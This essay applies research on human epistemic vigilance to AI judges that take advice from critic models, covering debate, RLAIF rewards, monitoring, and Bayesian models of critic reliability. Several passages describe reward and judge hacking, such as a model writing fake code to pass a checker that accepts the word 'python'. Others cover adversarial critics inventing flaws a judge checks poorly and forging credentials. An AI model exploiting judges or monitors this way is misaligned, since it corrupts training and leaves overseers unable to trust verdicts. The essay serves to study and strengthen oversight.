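# Epistemic Vigilance in AI Judges That Take Advice from Other Models

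## Why an AI judge needs to decide whom to trust

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, often use one model to evaluate another's output. The evaluating model, called a judge, reads an answer, a program or the record of an agent's actions and returns a verdict. Under the definition in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the verdict can be a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. Developers use judges mainly because of the volume of output to evaluate. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak observe in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) that experts need substantial effort to annotate a few thousand outputs, while a deployed system produces that many in seconds.

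AI judges often get help from a separate model, the adviser, which may recommend a verdict, critique the work, list criteria or supply a reference answer. This advice may be right, mistaken or written to mislead, and the adviser may know more about the task than the judge does. People are in much the same position when they take advice from each other. Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ability to accept the sound parts of such advice and reject the rest. It differs from general distrust, which would prevent a person from learning anything from others.

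### Where the verdicts go

An AI judge can grade benchmark answers that a simple program can't, such as summaries. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, so a bad verdict distorts how the models are ranked.

The stakes are more immediate in monitoring, which is meant to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring that include a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, with people responding at the end. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

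Judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that received higher rewards. When a judge supplies the rewards, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They sampled the judge eight times for each solution and used the share of votes in the solution's favour as the reward, so six votes out of eight gave a reward of 0.75.

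The choice of a weaker judge was deliberate. A developer training its next model has only earlier models to judge it with, and Kenton and colleagues expect that the trained model will often become more capable than its judge. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system reliably when the supervisor is scarce or less capable than the system. One proposed solution is to have a strong model advise the weak judge, which might help it judge better. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer before the judge, while in debate two models argue against each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares the two procedures on programming and logic tasks, using a loose form of debate in which the second model, the critic, may also agree with the first.

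### A program, a critique and a weak judge

In one of their cases, a contest problem gives a whole number n and asks how many points one has to block. When n is 0, the answer is 1, because only the origin has to be blocked. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B submits a program that sets a variable m to 1, doubles m while m is less than n, and prints 4m. The same model, acting as critic, objects that the program fails when n is 0 because it prints 0 instead of 1. The judge is the smaller gpt-oss-20B, which solves 59% of such problems by itself, compared with 68% for the larger model.

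The critic made a mistake. When n is 0, the doubling never starts, m stays at 1, and the program prints 4. But 4 is also wrong, so the objection is still valid. The judge responded with a table of test cases, in which it claimed that the program has a special rule that prints 1 when n = 0. The program has no such rule, but the judge dismissed the critique and passed the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

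### What the judge takes on with each kind of advice

Suppose the critic had returned only a recommended verdict, "this program is wrong". A judge that accepted it would be accepting the critic's whole assessment without seeing any of the reasoning. Its only alternative would be to solve the problem from scratch, and if it could do that reliably, it would not need the critic.

With a critique, a judge has to accept less at a time. The objection above contains three separate claims: 0 is an allowed input, the right answer for it is 1, and the program prints something else. A judge can accept the first two, correct the detail in the third and still draw the right conclusion itself. That last step matters because a true critique can support a false conclusion. Elasky and colleagues found a coding benchmark with a test that required three files with the same name in one place, which no file system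 allows. A critic who reports that a program fails this test is correct, even though the program may be fine.

With criteria, the adviser's influence moves to an earlier point. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The criteria should be written in ordinary language, explicitly related to one another, separable into independent units, and open to independent checking. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out how a training system commonly turns them into a reward. The judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the system computes

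$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and z_k is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. (A criterion that describes a fault can carry a negative weight, which lowers the top of the fraction and leaves the bottom alone.)

Suppose an adviser proposes three criteria for the contest program: it runs without crashing (weight 5), it is easy to read (3) and it is short (2). The program meets all three and earns 10/10, a reward of 1. If a fourth criterion with weight 10 requires the program to be right when n is 0, the program fails it and the reward drops to 10/20, or 0.5. The judge marks every criterion correctly in both cases. But by accepting the adviser's criteria, it also accepts the adviser's view of what counts and how much, and careful marking cannot make up for a missing criterion.

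A judge given a reference answer is expected to count an answer as correct if it agrees with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do this by replacing correct references with wrong ones and instructing thirteen judge models to grade against whatever reference they were given. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy by that standard fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because judges tended to mark answers wrong when they matched the reference but contradicted what the model had learned. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Lee and colleagues count overriding the reference as a failure. It is one under those instructions, but a judge whose job is to find the truth should override a bad reference.

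Using a reference also assumes that good answers resemble each other. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho, a correct reference helped judges on questions with a single answer. But a news article can have many good summaries, and when judges saw a correct reference summary beside the source article, they lost 82% of the precision that the article had added.

### Two errors, and why distrust is no protection

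A judge can accept bad advice or reject good advice, and both errors do harm. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice are sound, a judge that accepts everything makes 20 mistakes, and whoever controls the adviser controls the verdict. A judge that rejects everything makes 80 mistakes and leaves its developer with the same unaided judge that was too weak to begin with. If only 20 of the 100 were sound, the counts would swap. Neither judge's response is useful, because it doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. Researchers therefore measure how readily a judge yields overall (response bias) separately from how much more readily it yields to right advice than to wrong (sensitivity).

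A stubborn judge can also make a critic harder to train. When Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to write convincing critiques, the critic learned slowly, and they suspect that the judge was "too noisy and stubborn" to reward good critiques consistently.

A judge that rejects good advice can end up endorsing a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). The judge that dismissed the objection about n = 0 produced a false positive. In another transcript from Elasky and colleagues, the judge produced a false negative. The program passed all ten hidden tests, and both the model that wrote it and the critic correctly described how it worked. The judge overruled them because of a bug it had made up, which an explicit condition in the program rules out.

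Critics also report bugs that don't exist. One critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that lowers a counter, and reported a wrong output. When the program's author pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that trusted the trace would have marked the correct program as wrong.

In training, false positives usually do more harm than false negatives. Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer. A common training method samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the spread of the rewards, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. The model can still earn reward under this method if the judge wrongly rejects right answers in a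 certain format, because it can give right answers in another format. But if the judge wrongly accepts something the model can reproduce at will, the model produces more of it, and the judge's error rate rises as training continues.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They built errors into a perfect checker for decimal sums. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the model stopped using that format and became about as good as a model trained without errors, but took longer to get there. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about step 50. The training method relied on comparing rewards within a group of answers, so improvement stalled once almost every answer in a group earned the same reward. The worst case was a checker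 that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing imitation code with arbitrary numbers as its output, and its real performance fell almost to zero.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude from 58 studies that whether the model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Learning to exploit a judge's errors instead of doing the task well is called judge hacking. Judges make it easier because they tend to err towards acceptance. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and procedures that Elasky and colleagues examined, false positives made up at least 70% of the judge's errors.

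The evidence shows only that false positives are usually more harmful than false negatives, not that they always are. Egashira and colleagues also built in a false positive that the model could hardly exploit, and it only delayed learning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that a small judge readily accepted right answers, accepted more wrong ones than a larger judge did, and gave poor rewards for training. But each judge had only one training run, and the paper states that its results do not show that false positives are intrinsically more harmful.

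### Judging the speaker and judging the message

How, then, could a judge tell good advice from bad? It can assess the adviser, or it can assess the advice.

To assess the adviser, a judge needs the adviser's record or knowledge of its incentives. Records can be informative. Over 982 programs, gpt-oss-120B as critic disagreed with the author 18.1% of the time. It objected to a wrong program in 15.1% of all cases and to a correct one in 3.0%, so about five in six of its objections were sound. For a weaker critic, Qwen3.5-35B, the figure was about two in three. A judge with the first record would have had good reason to look again at n = 0. But Elasky and colleagues could compile these figures only because hidden tests showed which programs were right. Developers most want judges where no such tests exist, and there the record is usually missing too.

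A judge can partly rely on an adviser's incentives to decide whether to trust it. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the critic's reward was 1 minus the author's, so the critic gained whenever the judge disbelieved the author, whether or not the solution had a bug. Some critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, while others were prompted to present the strongest evidence against the solution. An objection from a critic with the first prompt is stronger evidence of a flaw, because a critic with the second will object either way. A judge can't make that adjustment if it doesn't know which prompt the critic received. Credentials are also easy to forge when the judge receives only text, because an adviser can claim a spotless record in one sentence.

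The judge is left to assess the message itself, and its ability to do so is limited. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question themselves and then use their answer as a reference. They became much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right. When it was wrong they got worse, because a confident mistake led them to penalise correct answers. The method therefore helps most on the questions where the judge least needs advice. A judge can also lack information. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that retrieved three passages on the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that they gave no basis for an estimate. A judge that saw only the reply found no fault in three separate runs. When shown the passages, it pointed to the one with a price range.

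The difficulty is only partial, because checking a claim often takes less competence than producing it. It takes some insight to find that the contest program fails on an input of 0, but very little to confirm it by tracing a few lines of code with n set to 0. Elasky and colleagues describe a useful judge as one that treats the critic's words as claims to verify, and a poor judge as one that treats them as "testimony to summarize". This distinction is easy to act on for programs. Elasky and colleagues leave open, as a hypothesis, whether it carries over to something like a research proposal, where the flaw may be a hidden causal assumption and there is no input to try.

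## How people judge what they are told

People constantly choose between checking a claim and taking someone's word for it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) brought together what philosophers and psychologists had learned about how people make this choice in *Epistemic Vigilance*. They argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation, and that communication would be too risky without them.

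The risk arises because a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener. Telling the truth is often the best way to do that, but not always. Sperber and colleagues worry less about honest mistakes. Other people are wrong about as often as the listener is, and they know things the listener doesn't, so someone who relied blindly on their competence could still benefit overall. Relying blindly on their honesty would be more dangerous, because liars could exploit it.

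Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone pays some attention to where others are going. They watch more closely when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive.

### Understanding a claim and accepting it

Some psychologists think that people believe first and doubt afterwards. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s, participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When something distracted them during the signal, they later tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert proposed that people automatically accept a sentence as they take it in, and that distraction can block the further step of rejecting it.

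Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care whether the statements were true, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star. They point to a later experiment in which Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance.

In their own account, a listener works out what a message would mean if it were true and worth saying, and decides separately whether to believe it. Suppose Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner. Andy, who thinks of Joan as an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." The easiest reading for Andy to believe is that Joan has some money rather than none, which is true of nearly everyone. But he takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because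 only that would answer his objection. He has understood a claim that contradicts what he believed, and he can still reject it.

Andy has to bring his beliefs about Joan to mind to understand Barbara, so he notices the contradiction without a separate search. Sperber and colleagues think people do most of their checking of content this way, as a by-product of comprehension that takes little extra effort. The checking is imperfect because only a small part of what a person knows comes to mind, and a contradiction with the rest can go unnoticed.

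When a listener hears something that contradicts what he believes, his response depends on how much he trusts the source and how confident he is in the belief. He ignores a drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner. If he had guessed that Gil was in his early twenties, he corrects the guess when Gil says, "I'm 29." The choice is harder when a trusted source contradicts a firm belief. Suppose he is sure that Gil is a doctor, but Lucy, whom he trusts, says Gil is only 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so he has to lower his confidence in either Lucy or his belief that Gil is a doctor, and he can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

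### What arguments are for

A speaker who expects this kind of check can use it by giving an argument, which lets a listener accept a conclusion he wouldn't have taken on the speaker's word. In another of their examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. Instead, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy may have noticed the trips himself, and if not, he will probably believe her about something so ordinary. He can then judge how well the trips support her conclusion without having to trust her opinion.

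Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning is mainly for producing arguments that convince others and evaluating the arguments others make. The theory predicts that people will look mostly for reasons that support their own side, and psychologists have observed this confirmation bias in many experiments. The bias is a defect when someone is thinking alone, but it can be efficient when people who disagree all want the right answer, because each of them searches for one side's arguments and examines the other side's critically. Debates before a human or model judge rely on the same division of labour. In a group that already agrees, nobody examines the arguments critically, and members tend to adopt more extreme versions of their beliefs.

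All of this assumes that the listener can evaluate the argument. PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, a summary of a talk, adds that audiences often can't evaluate experts' arguments, which can then serve to "impress, seduce, or intimidate". A weak judge is in the same position when it reads a long technical critique from a stronger model.

### Judging the speaker

A listener who can't evaluate an argument can still assess the person making it. According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable speaker must be competent, meaning they have real information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it with this listener. Both vary with the situation. In their example, Joan can generally be trusted on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself".

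Tracking all this for every speaker and topic would take a lot of effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. In a study by Willis and Todorov, participants rated the trustworthiness of strangers' faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and these ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. But this shows only that the impressions are stable. They could all be wrong, as Michaelian (2013) points out in *The Evolution of Testimony*. For instance, people rate baby-faced strangers as more trustworthy, but there is no apparent reason why such strangers would be.

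People rely on reputation to judge speakers they have never dealt with. This works in a small group whose members know each other and can compare their experiences. Sperber and colleagues observe that in a large group, people often accept a reputation and pass it on simply because others have. The same problem affects any widely shared belief. Agreement among ten people is strong evidence only if they reached the belief independently. If all ten heard it from one source, a listener should ask how good that source is. Institutions such as professional certification, cross-examination and peer review do some of the checking that individuals can't.

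### What children do with a speaker's record

The clearest evidence that people track competence comes from children. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 children. In one, two speakers gave conflicting names for a new object after one had named familiar objects correctly and the other had named them incorrectly. Four-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, predicted which speaker would be right, preferred to ask her, and accepted the name she gave. Both age groups, however, preferred a knowledgeable speaker to an ignorant one.

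A child in that experiment could succeed by trusting anyone who had ever been right, distrusting anyone who had ever been wrong, or keeping a rough count. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) separated these strategies by varying how often each speaker was right. In their first experiment, 21 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds watched films in which two women named four familiar objects. An inaccurate speaker called a brush a plate, for example. The women then gave different names to four unfamiliar objects, such as a toilet flapper, which one might call a "toma" and the other a "danu". A second experiment added a pair of speakers who were each sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

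The table gives the accuracy of each pair, whether each strategy would pick out the better speaker, and whether the children did.

| Accuracy of the two speakers | Trust anyone who was ever right | Distrust anyone who was ever wrong | Count errors | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 100% and 25% | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
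| 75% and 0% | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 75% and 25% | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The three-year-olds' results are consistent with no longer trusting a speaker after a single error, while four-year-olds behave as if they keep count of errors. The difference matters in practice because someone who rejects every adviser after one mistake will soon have none to consult.

These three-year-olds did pass the simplest test, which those in Koenig and Harris's study had failed. Pasquini and colleagues had made the speakers easier to tell apart. The experimenter referred to each woman by the colour of her shirt, and the women kept the same seats and named four familiar objects instead of three. So the younger children may have struggled partly because they had trouble remembering who had said what.

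A speaker's good record can also lead children to accept a mistake. In the film with the 75% speaker, the two women each gave a different wrong name for one familiar object. Seven children accepted a wrong name anyway, generally the one given by the woman who had been right before.

Benevolence seems to be harder for children to use. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with children aged three to five. Even three-year-olds preferred what a puppet described as kind told them over what a mean one did. But when told that a puppet was a big liar who always tells lies, three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over inferred that the opposite of what it said was true. In the last study, the children heard only that a mean puppet did not want them to find a sweet,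 and had to infer that it would mislead them about the hiding place. That ability appeared at around four and kept improving for another two years. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties*, suggest that preschoolers approach speech with trust, which helps them communicate but makes them slow to notice deception.

Michaelian fairly objects to using these studies as evidence that people are good at vigilance. The children either watched the speaker get things wrong or heard from the experimenter that the puppet was mean or a liar. The studies therefore show that children can use evidence of unreliability once they have it, but not that they can identify a liar without a warning.

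### Lie detection

Adults mostly can't do that either, at least from a speaker's behaviour. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each watched 16 strangers speak for just under a minute and said who was lying. Usually half the messages were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the judges were right 54% of the time. The best sample of judges averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but after allowing for chance, most studies were within a few points of the average.

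Bond and DePaulo report that judges correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. This means they believed 61% of true statements and 53% of false ones. The eight-point difference is their sensitivity, and it is small. They were also biased towards belief, accepting about 57% of all statements.

People often look for the wrong signs of lying. Michaelian cites a survey covering 75 countries in which 64% of respondents said that liars look away. Of 46 studies of this, five found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found that they do it less, and 35 found no difference. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that judgements of lying correlate at 0.59 with impressions of incompetence. An honest speaker who is nervous and fumbling is therefore at a disadvantage against a fluent liar.

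But better knowledge of the signs of lying would be of limited help, because there are few real signs. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher whose work Michaelian draws on, compares detecting lies to a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which everybody scores about 55. Perhaps ten of the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other 90 are so hard that everyone guesses. On this view, a few people lie so badly that almost anyone would catch them, and the rest lie without giving themselves away. That would explain why training and professional experience make so little difference.

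Levine's truth-default theory starts from the same facts. In his account, people presume that others are honest until something prompts them to doubt it. This leaves them open to occasional deceit, but Levine considers it a good policy because most communication is honest most of the time. For example, if 95 of 100 statements are honest, someone who believes them all makes five mistakes. Someone who sorts them with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found catches two or three of the five lies but wrongly rejects 37 honest statements, which makes about 40 mistakes.

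The calculation is a little unfair to the sceptic, since people in a lie-detection experiment expect lies and would doubt less in ordinary life. It also counts every mistake equally, although believing one lie about an investment can do more harm than doubting 37 true remarks. It mainly shows that how well default trust works depends on how honest other people are.

### Is it the listener or the speaker who keeps communication honest?

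Michaelian uses these findings against Sperber and colleagues. He accepts that people watch for deception, but the lie-detection experiments suggest that they rarely catch liars. If communication is still reliable enough to be worth having, that must be mostly because speakers are honest.

Michaelian then explains why speakers would be honest even when listeners are easy to fool. Lying harms liars socially when others find out later, and it distresses anyone who has grown up with norms against it. Above all, it takes mental effort. A liar has to invent a consistent story, hold back the truth, act the part, and watch both himself and the listener for signs of trouble. Researchers have found that lies become easier to spot when the liar has to do something else at the same time, which fits this account. In Michaelian's view, listeners trust by default and deliberately scrutinise a speaker only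 when they notice something odd.

Sperber's reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), reverses the explanation by arguing that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. The 2010 paper had already argued that vigilance limits the situations in which lying benefits the speaker. If so, successful vigilance would produce a low rate of lying, and a low rate therefore doesn't show that listeners can do without vigilance.

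Part of this disagreement is about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian counts only detection at the moment of speaking. He treats finding out later, from physical evidence or other people, as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. Yet his own account depends on listeners finding out later and holding the lie against the speaker, since otherwise lying would carry no social penalty. On a broader definition, that is vigilance too. The rest of the disagreement is about how much people would lie if nobody ever checked, which is a factual question. The emotional strain and effort of lying give some reason to think they wouldn't do it constantly. The lie-detection experiments can't settle this, because they measure only how well listeners detect lies.

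Michaelian also limits his argument to vigilance about honesty. He suspects that vigilance about competence contributes little too, but he doesn't try to show it, so his criticism doesn't apply to the four-year-olds' ability to track errors.

Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, argues that people evaluate messages carefully and are not by nature conformist or eager to follow prestigious leaders. He says they tend to reject messages that clash with what they already believe. They also consider whether the speaker is likely to know, has the listener's interests at heart, and will have to answer for a mistake.

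The lie-detection results test only a narrow skill, so they are less of a problem for this view than they seem to be. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker or had training or technical aids. A judge who watches a stranger for 52 seconds usually has no record to consult and no way to check the story. Michaelian replies to a similar defence that people are no better at detecting lies in close relationships. That is a good reason to doubt that familiarity helps people read faces and voices, but it doesn't show that listeners would do equally badly if they had the speaker's record, knew what the speaker stood to gain, and had time to check.

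### Remembering where a claim came from

Using a speaker's record requires remembering who said what, and people are not very good at that. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the standard account of how they do it. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, explains the central idea that memories don't normally come labeled with their origin, so people infer it from the memories' features. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place than memories of imagined ones, which contain more traces of the effort of imagining. So a person who remembers a scene in vivid detail will usually conclude that she saw it.

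This inference is usually quick and unconscious, but it is sometimes slow and deliberate, as when someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to deliberate when a mistake would have serious consequences.

The inference can go wrong because the features overlap. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some waking events. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, people often remember hearing that he broke it. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, witnesses remembered details as part of an event when questioners had introduced those details afterward. Errors are more common when the possible sources resemble each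 other, when attention is divided, and when people have little time to decide or apply loose standards.

Vigilance can fail when people remember a claim but forget who made it. Suppose someone reads a persuasive article about a medicine, then learns that the manufacturer paid for it and rightly discounts the article. A month later, she may still remember the arguments but not who paid for them. She is then more persuaded than she was when she first discounted the article, although she has learned nothing new. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

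The sleeper effect, in which a discredited message becomes more persuasive over time, doesn't happen with every such message. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available experiments and found that persuasion grew when both the arguments and the reason for discounting them had made a strong impression at first. The effect was larger among people who were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the warning came after the message rather than before. The timing makes sense, because a reader who learns only at the end that the manufacturer paid for the message has missed the chance to question each argument while reading it, and has to remember to discount the arguments later.

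### How far people move towards advice

Lie-detection experiments ask whether someone believes a statement. Experiments on advice measure how much it changes a numerical estimate. The participant gives an estimate, sees someone else's, and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the participant moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

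Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1840, hears an adviser say 1890, and settles on 1855. The weight of advice is 15/50, or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she settled halfway between the two dates, and 1 that she adopted the advice entirely.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people weigh their own opinion more heavily than an adviser's, a tendency the paper calls egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but can't see the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, which seems like a milder version of the three-year-olds' rule.

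Discounting advice is often a mistake. The canal opened in 1869, so the initial guess was 29 years too early and the advice 21 years too late. The final answer of 1855 was off by 14 years, whereas averaging the guess and the advice would have given 1865, which is off by four. Averaging helps most when two people err in opposite directions, as they did here. When both err in the same direction, the average is still at least as accurate as the worse guess. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people tend to choose one estimate or the other, and that most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

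Their finding also shows that a mean weight can hide how individuals responded. If seven people ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the mean weight is 0.3, though nobody gave it that weight. Nor can a single weight reveal sensitivity, which has to be measured by comparing the weights someone gives to good and bad advice.

People believe more than half of the lies that strangers tell them, yet they resist honest advice. The two kinds of experiment differ in whether the listener already has an opinion. Someone watching a stranger talk about himself usually has no opinion for the story to contradict, whereas someone who has just committed herself to an answer of 1840 gets advice that conflicts with it. Both results fit Mercier's view that people are fairly easy to inform about things on which they have no opinion, but hard to move once they have one.

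### What carries over to a model judge

Of the ways people judge what they are told, checking the message itself carries over best to model judges. A judge can compare a critique with what it has learned, trace a program, or check whether a conclusion follows, regardless of who wrote the critique. This method has the same weakness in models as in people, because correct advice will conflict with a judge's mistaken beliefs, as correct answers did in *Do Before You Judge*.

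Judging the speaker is much harder for a language model than for a person. People learn who is talking partly through things the message can't change, such as a face, a voice, or the memory of bad advice the speaker gave before. A model that judges text receives the message and any information about its source in one sequence. Developers can mark off the parts of that sequence and train the model to respect the markings, but the source label is still text in the same context as the message, so an adviser can easily forge its credentials. Tests on models are needed to show whether they give claimed credentials the right weight.

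While a written label remains in its context, a judge can read a claim's source instead of inferring it as a person relying on memory would, so the forgetting behind the sleeper effect need not occur. The source can still be lost when a system shortens a long record before passing it on. If a summary turns "the critic claims that the program fails when n is 0" into "the program fails when n is 0", the next judge receives the claim without its source and has no reason to discount it.

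Many judges also start each evaluation with no memory of earlier ones. The four-year-olds formed a sensible preference after hearing a speaker name only four objects, but a judge without memory can't collect even that much evidence about a critic. It will treat a critic that has misled it a hundred times like one it has never encountered. A developer can put the critic's record into the prompt if someone has kept one.

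Several advisers may not help much if they are copies of one model. Copies have the same training and are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so agreement among ten copies is closer to one source repeated ten times than to ten independent sources. The same concern applies to the contest program, where one model served as both author and critic.

The argument for default trust depends on speakers having reasons to be honest, and an adviser model may lack them. It has no friendships to lose, and a false critique may take it no more effort than a true one. If nobody records its errors, its reputation doesn't suffer either. If it is trained with a reward that depends only on whether the judge believes it, a misleading critique is rewarded whenever the judge fails to notice. Michaelian could point to deterrents to lying that don't depend on the listener at the time. An adviser trained this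 way may have none, in which case Sperber's claim applies fully, and the adviser's honesty depends on how vigilant the judge is.

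## Formal models of how much advice is worth

How far an objection should move a judge depends on how often the critic objects to wrong answers and how often it objects to right ones. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It makes 240 correct objections and 70 mistaken ones, so an answer that draws an objection has a 240 in 310 chance of being wrong, or about 77%. An answer that draws none has a 60 in 690 chance, or about 9%.

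The rule is easier to extend in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{right})}$$

Before the objection, the odds that the answer is wrong are 3 to 7. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is 0.8/0.1, or 8. The objection therefore raises the odds to 24 to 7, which is again a probability of 77%.

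The likelihood ratio measures how strong the objection is as evidence, but whether to act on it also depends on the starting odds. A judge that passed all 1,000 answers would make 300 mistakes, and one that always followed the critic would make 130. But if only 50 of the answers were wrong, the same critic would make 40 sound objections and 95 mistaken ones. A judge that followed it would then make 105 mistakes, compared with 50 for one that ignored it. An objection would still raise the chance of an error from 5% to 30%, which is a good reason to recheck the answer but not to reject it outright.

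### When the critic may be an adversary

These figures assume that the critic is trying to help. Suppose instead that there is an even chance it is an adversary with the rates reversed, objecting to 10% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. On average, the judge should then expect objections to 45% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an objection leaves the chance of an error at 30%. If the chance of an adversary is only one in ten, an objection raises the chance of an error to 65%, rather than 77%.

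A critic known to be an adversary would be more useful than one that only might be. An objection from it would lower the chance of an error to 5%, so the judge could do the opposite of what it recommended, as the older children did with the puppet that always lied. This would work only until the adversary adapted.

A judge can also learn about the critic and the answer at the same time. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) cites formal Bayesian models of this kind by Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, among others. Suppose a developer includes an answer that the judge already knows is wrong, and the critic objects to it. The helpful critic is eight times as likely as the adversary to object, so the probability that the critic is helpful rises from 50% to 89%. If the critic instead objects to an answer that the judge is 99% sure is right,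 the probability falls to 12%, so a judge that is confident but mistaken would dismiss a helpful critic.

Without such a history, the judge has to check whether the flaw named in the objection is real. Suppose that every objection to a wrong answer names a real flaw, and that the judge's check confirms 90% of real flaws and 15% of invented ones. An objection that passes the check then raises the chance of an error from 30% to 72%, even though the judge doesn't know which kind of critic wrote it. But the 15% is an average, and an adversary can invent the kinds of flaw that this judge is worst at checking.

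### Two critics with the same blind spots

Suppose a second critic objects at the same rates as the original, helpful one, and its errors are independent. It objects to 192 of the 240 wrong answers that the original objected to, and to 7 of the 70 right ones. An answer that both critics object to has a 192 in 199 chance of being wrong, or about 96%. But if the second critic makes exactly the same mistakes as the original, it repeats all 310 objections and the chance stays at 77%.

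A correlation of 0 means two critics' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. Most real pairs fall somewhere between. At a correlation of 0.5, when both critics object, the work they reviewed has about an 85% chance of containing an error, so the second critic adds less than half of what an independent one would.

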